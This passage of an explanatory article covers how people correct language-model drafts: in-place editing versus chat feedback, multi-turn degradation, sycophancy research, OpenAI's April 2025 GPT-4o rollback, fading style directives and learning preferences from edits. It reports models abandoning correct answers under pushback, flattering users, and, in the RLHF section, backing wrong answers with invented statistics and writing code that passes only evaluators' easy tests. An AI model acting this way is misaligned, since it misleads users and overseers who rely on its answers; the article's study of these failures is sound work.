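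Part of the advantage on GPQA may also come from GPT-5-mini's ability. It is much stronger than the models under test, and an edit puts its wording directly into the solution, so it may have done some of the reasoning for them. When Choi and colleagues weakened the feedback so that it pointed out an error without correcting it, in-place feedback still did better than chat. They attribute this to the old mistake being deleted, so that the model can't return to it.

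The simulated editor was also unreliable, making an appropriate edit only 40.6% of the time on MATH-hard with Gemma. When it failed, it usually repaired the error incompletely or left text that depended on it. Choi and colleagues argue that experts would edit better and gain more, which is plausible but untested on these problems. All the models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters. Most commercial providers do not let developers continue a reply from an edited point, so the method's effect on the strongest models is unknown.

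### Measuring the three failures separately

An accuracy score cannot distinguish a model that ignored a correction from one that applied it but introduced another error. Choi and colleagues told these failures apart using logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark. The model fills in a grid with details about each house's occupant, such as their name, drink and hobby, and each cell has one correct value. After each attempt, a program gave the model the correct values for up to four wrong cells. The researchers then compared each attempt with the next using three ratios.

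| Measure | Calculation | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content kept (Correctness-Preserving Ratio) | Cells right in both attempts ÷ cells right in the earlier one | Breaking something that was right |
| Flagged errors fixed (Feedback Acceptance Ratio) | Flagged cells that are right in the next attempt ÷ all flagged cells | Ignoring the correction |
| Unflagged errors fixed (Correction Through Reasoning Ratio) | Unflagged wrong cells that are right in the next attempt ÷ all unflagged wrong cells | Not carrying the correction through |

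With chat feedback, the three smaller models kept more than 90% of the correct cells in every round. Even a model that kept exactly 90% would spoil two claims in one revision of a draft with 20 correct ones. As the conversation grew longer, the models fixed a smaller share of the flagged errors. They eventually fixed less than 10% of the unflagged errors, so by then correcting one error rarely led a model to make the other changes needed.

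In-place feedback fixed more of the unflagged errors in every round and more of the flagged ones in later rounds. However, the models sometimes revisited an edited cell while reasoning and overwrote the correction.

Participants in a small user study noticed the same faults. All fifteen had written at least one academic paper in English, and they revised summaries that Gemma 3 27B had generated of papers they knew well. They worked by chat, by in-place editing, and with a free choice between the two for each correction. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated in-place editing better than chat on satisfaction with the final text, fatigue, and the three qualities that the ratios measure. The gap was largest for fatigue. Participants complained that in chat the model repeated mistakes they had corrected and undid edits they had accepted, and that they had to reread the whole summary with every new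 draft.

The free choice scored highest on all five questions. Participants often reorganised a summary by chat and then corrected details by hand, and some found editing of little help when they did not know how to fix a passage. The ratings come from 15 people in 90-minute sessions, so they are better evidence of how tiring the work is than of whether the summaries became more accurate.

### Why long conversations make corrections harder

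Choi and colleagues also regenerated the chat revisions with only the problem, the latest attempt and the latest feedback in the context. Compared with this shorter context, the full conversation helped the models keep correct cells but made two of the three, Gemma and Llama, worse at fixing errors that the feedback had not named. The researchers suspect that a long history encourages models to copy earlier content, whether good or bad.

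Errors can build up in a conversation even when the user never says anything false. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into short pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. For a maths problem about making snowballs, the user might first ask how long the job will take and only later mention that some of the snowballs melt. Across 15 models and six tasks, average scores were 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Scores fell even when an instruction had only two pieces.

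Missing information often has the same effect as a mistake. The models in the test tended to give a full answer too early, filling the gaps with guesses, so a fact that arrived later had to work as a correction. They then relied too heavily on their earlier wrong answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Putting all the pieces of information into one message restored 95.1% of the original performance, which rules out the rewording as the main cause.

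Giving models information in pieces hurt their consistency more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the best runs (90th percentile) with the worst (10th). The best scores fell by 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Setting the temperature to zero hardly helped, because one different word early on can change the rest of a conversation. A correction that fails in one chat may therefore work in another.

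Restating everything helps, but it helps less when the old attempts are still in the conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the information came in pieces and 76.6 when the user repeated all of it in a last message. It scored 90.9 when it received the same information as a single message in a new chat, so keeping the old conversation lowered the score by about 14 points even after a full restatement.

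Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because they misunderstand what users mean, not because they lack ability. That fits the high scores for complete instructions. Under either explanation, a reviewer can address the problem in much the same way, by spelling out what the model would otherwise guess.

The problem persists in 2026 models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models, again with a simulated user. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instructions lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and as much as 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The smaller losses are weak evidence of progress, because some of the difference between the studies comes from the method. GPT-4o's score fell by about 0.28 in the first study but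 by 0.193 in the second.

Li and colleagues then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear right answer, this fixed 50.9% of the failed conversations but made 14.7% of the successful ones fail. The net gain was only 5.6 percentage points because successes were more than twice as common as failures. In a smaller test, filler of the same length as the original replies worked equally well, so the replies' content mattered, not just their length.

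The effect of removing the earlier replies depended on the task. It raised scores by 0.223 when the model had to write commands for other software, but lowered them by 0.133 in programming, probably because the earlier code was worth keeping. The researchers also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one such change improved the result. Most of the changes made no difference, though, and how recent a reply was barely predicted whether removing it would help. Some of the improvements were also luck. When the researchers reran 60 of the most influential changes twice more, 17 did not have the same kind of effect every time.

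### Wording and placing a correction

None of these experiments compared different wordings of a human reviewer's comment, so any advice on wording is an inference from them. For the sentence about the Great Fire, a good chat correction might be:

> The fire burned for four days, from 2 to 6 September 1666, not for nearly two weeks. Correct the duration and recalculate the number of houses destroyed per day. The total of 13,000 is right. Change nothing else.

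The comment gives the true duration because models repaired more errors when the feedback was more specific. It mentions the daily figure because models seldom fix a dependent error unless someone points it out. The last two sentences are meant to protect the correct content, although it is uncertain how well such a request works.

With in-place editing, the reviewer changes "nearly two weeks" to "four days", keeps the figure of 13,000 houses, deletes "about 1,000 a day" and has the model continue from there. This removes the old duration and daily figure from the context, so the model cannot copy them from there. If the application does not allow in-place editing, the reviewer can edit a copy of the draft and paste it into a new chat, together with the original request and every requirement added since. A new chat is also worth starting after two or three failed rounds of correction, because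 later rounds tend to achieve little. Pasting in the latest draft keeps useful work that would be lost by starting from scratch.

A reviewer who suspects that two weeks is too long but doesn't know the true figure can still delete everything after "The fire burned for" and let the model finish the sentence. The model may supply the right duration once the wrong one is gone. But the deletion also removes the correct number of houses, so the reviewer has to check both figures in the new version.

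## When the reviewer is wrong

A person reviewing the draft about the Great Fire of London might object to the figure of 13,000 houses, which was correct, or miss the error in "nearly two weeks". A false objection does harm only if the model changes its answer in response, which raises b, the share of right answers that review makes wrong. Approving an error leaves it in place and lowers d, the share of errors that the reviewer flags. If the company later trains the model on that approval, the model can repeat the error in other conversations.

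### Giving up a right answer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers asked models questions from five datasets, then responded to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The answers often changed too. In one example, ChatGPT correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then switched to India, citing "FAO data."

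The "FlipFlop" experiment in *Are You Sure?* (2023) challenged models' answers with five different wordings, from a bare "Are you sure?" to a simulated user's claim to hold a doctorate in linguistics. Early studies of this kind found that chat models abandoned between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording, according to a summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026).

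Models still vary widely in how often they give up a right answer when challenged. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested reasoning models with repeated challenges of eight kinds. GPT-5.1 gave up the right answer at least once in 33 of 578 conversations, Gemini 2.5 in 103 of 640, and Claude 4.5 in 347 of 664. Most often the models came back to the right answer, but only after several rounds.

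An argument can make a model abandon a right answer even when nobody expresses disapproval. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options on 2,052 MMLU questions, then showed each argument to a model that had just answered correctly. No person took part, and the models' reasoning modes were off. Qwen3.5-35B switched in 17.5% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 23.4% and Llama 3.1-8B in 97.3%. On average, ten-sentence arguments worked about as well as one-sentence arguments. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the average switch rate by 7.1 percentage points, so a reviewer who adds "you told me the opposite yesterday" may sway the model more than they realise.

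Whether an answer changes depends partly on how far ahead it was. Yao and colleagues measure this as

**lead = log p(model's answer) − log p(suggested answer)**

If a model gives 90% to its own answer and 5% to the one the user suggests, its own answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between them, is about 2.9. At 50% and 40%, the lead is about 0.2. The suggested answer becomes the model's answer only if the user's message shifts the log ratio by at least the lead. A model may therefore change few answers because users hardly influence it, or because it started with large leads.

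Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, already leaned towards a claim placed in the question, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept a stated answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every version trained further as an assistant dropped right answers more often than its base model. Some of these had learned only from example answers, so training on human preferences cannot be the only cause. When the objection named another option, most of the assistants gave up high-confidence answers nearly as readily as low-confidence ones.

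### Does pushback at least repair the wrong answers?

A reviewer who objects to every answer can make a model less accurate, because the model may abandon right answers more often than it corrects wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models replaced about 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, but under the same pushback corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. At the first model's rates, objecting to every answer would lower accuracy from 70% to 44% or less.

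When a chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) was told that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were, it abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference training.

Larger models do better. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the gap between the rates closed at around 7 to 8 billion parameters in two model families, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Equal rates still lower accuracy when more than half of the initial answers are right. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), models played trainee therapists and received feedback on their diagnoses from a simulated mentor. The smallest model abandoned 12–16% of its correct diagnoses, and the larger ones abandoned almost none. The feedback helped overall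 in five of the seven conditions.

False criticism can be useful if it makes a model check its work. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and o4-mini improved on maths problems, after an initial drop, when they were told every time that their answers were incorrect. They improved more than when they were told every time that their answers were correct. The experiment also used voting among answers, which may account for some of the improvement. Maths suits this kind of feedback because a model can work the problem again.

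How easily a model gives way can depend on how the user disagrees, which a single score hides. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed scripted exchanges with eleven commercial models, with and without the user's objection, because a model sometimes changes its answer just because it is asked again. On 240 moral judgements, they found almost no relation between which models moved when the user stated the opposite opinion and which moved when the user disputed the answer without stating one. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38.1 percentage points, and a mild dispute moved them by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Claude Opus 5 did not move, even on the cases where its own answers were split.

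Most of the other models moved far more on judgements they were unsure of, by nearly 40 points on average. This seems to conflict with the small assistants' readiness to drop firm answers, though models may respond differently on moral judgements than on multiple-choice facts. In arithmetic, one of Huang and Zhang's models worked the problem again under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

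### False facts inside a request

A reviewer can also introduce an error without disputing anything the model wrote, for example by asking for a version for schoolchildren "that mentions the two weeks of fire". *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests how models respond to such errors. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or academic papers.

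The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the requests for help, less often than when asked directly whether a statement was true. They pushed back less when a statement was attributed to a textbook than when it was attributed to a friend. In 29.4% of the replies (60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), they mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, and most models tended to put the agreement first. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the phrases, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers.

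To find out whether readers notice such disagreement, the researchers had 300 crowdworkers rate false statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate) before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit statement that the claim was wrong reliably lowered the ratings. After reading one, English speakers still rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect disagreement, such as calling the claim an oversimplification, the shares were below 29%. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect disagreement lowered the ratings significantly.

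The replies to requests for help averaged 46.7 lines, and disagreement took up only two or three of those lines. The crowdworkers were not real students with an exam to pass, and many of the statements were technical. Still, a model can recognise a reviewer's error and mention it, and the reviewer may not realise they were wrong.

Starting the reply with "Wait a minute" made the models push back more often, in some cases as often as they did when asked directly. It also led some of them to object to true statements.

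### Resisting false corrections and accepting true ones

A model that accepts every correction will also accept false ones. Jiang and colleagues found that models already resist many valid corrections, and training them to stick to their answers to guard against false corrections can make this worse.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on four sets of questions. When a model was right, a scripted user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. When it was wrong, it received relevant evidence, presented either as a reference note or as something the user thought. The table gives averages over the four sets.

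| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected when the user claimed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 resists pressure fairly well and still responds to evidence, but training the other models to do both proved difficult. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced the share of right answers it abandoned by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected by about 50 points. Training Llama only to accept evidence made it give way more often on maths questions. The same resistance training made Qwen3 yield more on all four datasets. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components inside the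 models drive both behaviours, which may be why changing one so often disrupts the other.

Training on both goals together worked better. Ma and colleagues counted 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set in which it avoided a trade-off, although a few of the improvements were tiny. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had earlier also found that mixed training gave the best overall accuracy. Models trained only to resist persuasion scored 64.7% when it pointed away from the right answer and 22.4% when it pointed towards the right answer.

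*Resist and Update* (2026) reports the most lopsided result, from a model fine-tuned only for resistance, which resisted all the pressure in the test but accepted just 1% of the valid updates. It also reports the best result, from a training-free method that holds the model's answer to a reference, which resisted 92% of the pressure and accepted all the valid updates. Methods have therefore improved resistance and updating at once, but in narrow tests. Ma and colleagues' reference notes, for instance, always supported the right answer, so a model could score well by copying whatever looked like a source. The arguments in *Who Flips?* show what may happen when the supporting text is wrong.

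### Approving a wrong answer

A reviewer may also approve an error because the model has made it hard to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more likely. One small model answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choices, and another wrote programs.

The researchers trained the first model in two ways, one using a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and the other using a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the first model's answers. They could see the passage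 and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
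| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF, so their errors didn't come from a lack of effort. The trained question-answering model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test the evaluators thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the program from before training, whose faults were easy to find, passed 58.3%.

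Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that flaws in the training caused much of this. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passage at all. As a result, the model could learn only to sound right. According to their account, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, following earlier work in which judges had not seen the whole story.

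When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text mattered. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific training or the programming experiment, although they found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming prompts.

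The human results still measure how these particular models affected people, but the criticism undermines the claim that standard RLHF produces such models. Wen and colleagues' own control supports the criticism, since a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. The danger is greatest when whoever supplies the reward cannot check the answer, and many reviewers are in that position. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides newer evidence on subtler errors. In a marketplace test, an assistant's paltering (misleading people with true statements) harmed their decisions more after RLHF than before, while its vague wording harmed them less.

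### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has caused trouble. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

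The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks, so how much they contributed is unknown.

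Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was sincere, but it measured how pleasant the answers were to receive. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluations and the users' feedback, a decision it later called wrong.

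By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version that took about a day. It then committed to testing for sycophancy before release, letting behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer users an optional trial phase and to announce changes more fully, including small ones.

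### Correcting without misleading

A reviewer can reduce the risk of a false correction by supplying evidence along with the verdict. In Ma and colleagues' tests, all four models corrected more errors when the evidence came as a reference note than when the user presented it as their own view. In the fire example, the reviewer would paste in the encyclopedia entry with the dates instead of only writing "I think it was four days". While looking for the entry, the reviewer may also find that the objection was mistaken. A bad source can still mislead the model, so the source is worth checking.

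When the reviewer is unsure, a question is safer than a claim. "How many houses did the fire destroy?" does not suggest an answer, and in a new chat the model has no earlier answer to defend or abandon. But models have treated "Are you sure?" as an objection since researchers first tested it. A reviewer who wants to test a particular claim is more likely to draw disagreement by asking whether it is true than by mentioning it in passing.

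The reviewer then needs to check the revision against something other than the model's agreement. If the reviewer wrongly insisted on 1,300 houses and that figure appears in the new draft, its appearance is not evidence that it is right, even if the model now cites a source. Any disagreement from the model may be in a single sentence halfway down its reply, after a compliment. A persuasive draft that the reviewer is inclined to approve needs the same checks, such as looking up quotations and figures in the original source, or running a program on awkward inputs as well as easy ones.

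## Steering style by instructions, examples and edits

In matters of style, the reviewer's own preference is the standard. One reviewer might cut the phrase "quite incredibly" from an account of the Great Fire of London because it sounds gushing, while another might keep it because the readers are ten years old. Neither has made a mistake. An experimenter can use an encyclopedia to check how long the fire burned, but has no answer key for judging a revision of style.

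Even trained reviewers differ in what they want. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had three professional writers edit the same 50 paragraphs of model-generated prose. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average, and the other two made about six. The overlap between the passages they chose to edit was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same kind of fault. All three objected to a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to say that the numbers stared back, another wrote a new image, and the third deleted it.

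A reviewer can state a style preference as an instruction or show it by editing the text. A program can also try to infer the preference from the reviewer's edits or earlier writing, so that the next draft needs less work.

### Countable and judged directives

A short program can check instructions like "no more than 150 words" and "no exclamation marks" by counting. An instruction like "less formal" needs a judge, and judges disagree about whether a text meets it. The reviewer may not know how much less formal the text should be until they have read a revision that goes too far.

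Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested 14 models on both kinds. A simulated user adds requirements over the course of a conversation, and the tested model writes only the last reply, which has to meet all of them. If v is 1 for a requirement that the reply meets and 0 for one that it breaks, the result for a task with k requirements is

**task passed = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ**

so a single broken requirement fails the task. The countable part has 1,245 tasks with one to three rules each, such as using certain keywords a set number of times. The judged part has 1,471 tasks with a median of six requirements, such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide, and three model judges decide most of them.

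Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the countable rules but passed only 48.4% of the tasks. The average was 25.1%. The tasks were possible, because the researchers kept only those in which GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had met every rule in at least one of eight attempts. Most models' pass rate with three rules was about a third of their rate with one. The drop would be steeper if a model broke each rule independently. A model with a 41% pass rate on one rule would then pass about 7% of tasks with three (0.41³), instead of roughly 14%. Reasoning before the reply raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

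Models probably follow ordinary instructions better than this, because Xu and colleagues designed their test to be hard, and few reviewers care exactly how often a keyword appears.

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the judged requirements, but that result needs some caution because the model also wrote the requirements and was one of the three judges. The researchers also kept only tasks that it had solved. Replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the ranking. A score for tone is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a reviewer's request for "less formal" will succeed.

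### How directives fade

A reviewer who bans exclamation marks usually expects the ban to last for the rest of the conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models keep following such instructions. Simulated users gave 11 models 1,446 instructions taken from real chat logs, in conversations of 50 turns, and another model checked every reply. The simulated users never complained when a model broke an instruction. A reply counted as accurate only if it followed every instruction in force at that point.

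| How the user gave the directives | Average fall in accuracy, first to last reply | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Results were worst when the user added directives one at a time, as people do when they react to successive drafts. When the user replaced an old directive with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level and then fell again, often faster than before. Recent directives therefore work better than old ones. Repeating directives every few messages should help, although Canaverde and colleagues did not test this. In a trial on replies with known verdicts, the checking model wrongly failed 11.5% of those that complied. Such errors would lower scores throughout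 a conversation but do not explain why scores decline.

Xu and colleagues found no such decline between four and ten turns, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The conversations in *SEQUOR* were much longer, but the results may also differ because each model in *SEQUOR* continued from its own replies, while in *ComplexIF* a strong model had written all the earlier ones. Once a model has used an exclamation mark against instructions, that reply stays in the context as an example to copy, much as old errors do when a reviewer corrects facts by chat.

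*SEQUOR* says little about tone because it excludes directives on which its judges often disagreed, such as "Write a creative response." Other studies suggest that tone fades as well. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models were told to be sarcastic or cold, and over 100 turns both styles moved back towards each model's default. The sarcastic replies became less adversarial, especially from the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold ones became warmer in all three. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports a similar loss in models that generate speech. Placing the directive in the system message, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation, did not prevent the loss. A model could also retain information about the requested style without expressing it, so asking whether it remembers a directive is a poor test of whether it will follow it.

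### The em dash

Many readers take frequent em dashes as a sign that a model wrote the text, and compliance with a ban on them is easy to measure by counting. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT used to ignore such bans. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post that gave no figures that ChatGPT now obeys a ban placed in a user's custom instructions, which apply to all of that user's chats. OpenAI confirmed this in a post of its own, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*. But Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warns that a ban typed into a chat may still fail.

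Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays that models wrote under three sets of instructions. The first set had no restrictions. The second banned markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and bullet points, and the third added "Do not use em dashes." Each model wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words under each set. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No restrictions | No markdown | No markdown and no em dashes |
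|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

GPT-4.1 still used about four em dashes per essay despite the explicit ban, and about seven per 1,000 words in longer essays. Claude Opus 4.6 often used em dashes by default but used none under the ban. GPT-5.4 also used none, but it used so few by default that the ban changed little.

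Freeburg tested the models directly, without ChatGPT or its custom instructions, so these counts do not verify Altman's claim. They show that by early 2026 some models avoided em dashes even when the ban was in an ordinary prompt. Freeburg suggests that em dashes are left over from the markdown in the training data, and that later training strengthens or removes the tendency to use them. As Freeburg admits, this explanation is hard to test because it fits both a model that uses many em dashes and one that uses none.

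Even if a model fully obeys an instruction to avoid em dashes, the reviewer may not get what they wanted. The eight published human essays that Freeburg used for comparison ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so em dashes alone are weak evidence that a machine wrote the text. If the reviewer's real complaint is that the prose sounds generic, replacing em dashes with commas won't fix it.

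### What professional writers change

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers what made model-written prose sound wrong. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 1,057 paragraphs, averaging about 200 words, from instructions that the researchers had derived from published fiction, travel writing, food writing and essays. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then made 8,035 edits to the paragraphs. Each edit had one of seven labels. The researchers had created these by merging about 50 labels that eight writers used in a pilot study.

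| Fault | Example of the model's text | What the writer did |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | A sky that "seemed to hover" | Wrote "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | A long sentence on a friend's laughter and slurred speech | Split it into short sentences |
| Unnecessary exposition | A road casting "long shadows over the desolate landscape" | Wrote "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | A realisation that settled "like a heavy blanket" | Wrote "This time, though, she was alone." |
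| Purple prose | Sobs from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" | Wrote short sentences beginning "She cried" |
| Lack of detail | "Whispered concerns" about a doctor | Listed the injuries he treated |
| Inconsistent tense | Snowflakes that "began to drift" | Wrote "drifted" |

The first fault accounted for 28% of the edits, the second for 20%, exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. The prompts had told these 2024 models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to aim for simplicity and subtext, but the writers still had plenty of clichés to remove. The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers, who did not know which model had written what, rated their prose about equally. The word "unspoken" appeared in roughly 15% of the paragraphs.

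The researchers then tried to automate the editing in two steps. Given a few of the writers' edits as examples, a model first marked the faulty passages and named the fault in each. It then rewrote each passage using 25 example edits of the same type. The passages marked by the best models had an overlap of 0.46 with those the writers marked, not far below the overlap of 0.57 among the writers themselves.

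Twelve of the writers ranked the unedited, automatically edited and professionally edited versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing how the versions differed. Three writers judged each paragraph, and nobody ranked one they had edited. The professionally edited version had an average rank of about 1.5, the automatically edited one 1.99 and the unedited one about 2.5. Automatic editing therefore improved the prose, but not as much as the writers' editing did. The judges agreed only moderately, and they came from the same group as the editors, so other readers might rank the versions differently.

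For half of the paragraphs, the model received the passages that a writer had marked and only had to rewrite them. This did not help, as the average rank was 1.99 whether a writer or a model had found the faults. Telling a model where its mistake was led to far more repairs of reasoning errors, but here the weak step was the rewriting. Models did well at trimming purple prose, which mostly takes simpler wording, and poorly at adding detail. That makes sense, because a model that hasn't been told what the doctor treated can only invent it. A reviewer who finds a paragraph vague will probably get further by supplying the missing detail than by asking the model to be more specific.

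### Turning edits into rules

Editing every draft by hand is slow, and the next draft may have the same faults. In 2024 Gao and colleagues introduced PRELUDE, a test of whether a model can learn a user's preferences from edits, and CIPHER, a method of doing so that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method writes down what it has inferred and adds it to the context of later requests. With an invented example, it works like this:

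1. **Draft.** The user asks for a short account of the Great Fire, and the model writes: "The fire burned for four days and, quite incredibly, destroyed some 13,000 houses."
2. **Edit.** The user deletes "quite incredibly".
3. **Inferred rule.** The model compares the two versions and describes the preference behind the change: "Keep a neutral tone and leave out expressions of amazement."
4. **Retrieval.** The program stores the rule together with the task. When the user later asks for an account of the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, the program looks up similar past tasks, combines their rules and adds them to the prompt.
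5. **Next draft.** The model writes that the earthquake "set off a tsunami and fires that burned for days". Without the rule, it would have written "and, quite astonishingly, fires".

The cost to the user is the amount of editing, added up over all the drafts:

**total cost = Δ(draft 1, edited version 1) + Δ(draft 2, edited version 2) + …**

Here Δ is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The first edit has a distance of 2, counted in words. The second draft adds nothing if the user accepts it, so the total is 2, compared with 4 if the model had learned nothing. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found users had to edit least when the method combined retrieval with a separate step for inferring preferences.

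The third step is the most likely to go wrong, because many rules could explain a single deletion. "Never write 'quite incredibly'" is too narrow, since it would still allow "quite astonishingly." "Write shorter sentences" also fits the deletion but may be unrelated to what the user wanted. If the user had also corrected a date in the same edit, the model might even turn that correction into a style rule.

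*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PROSE, a method that tries to make the rules more precise. It learns from texts the user wrote independently rather than from edits. The model writes its own version of the user's text using its current description of the user's preferences, compares the two, and revises the description. It repeats this until the texts match, the description stops changing, or it reaches a set number of rounds.

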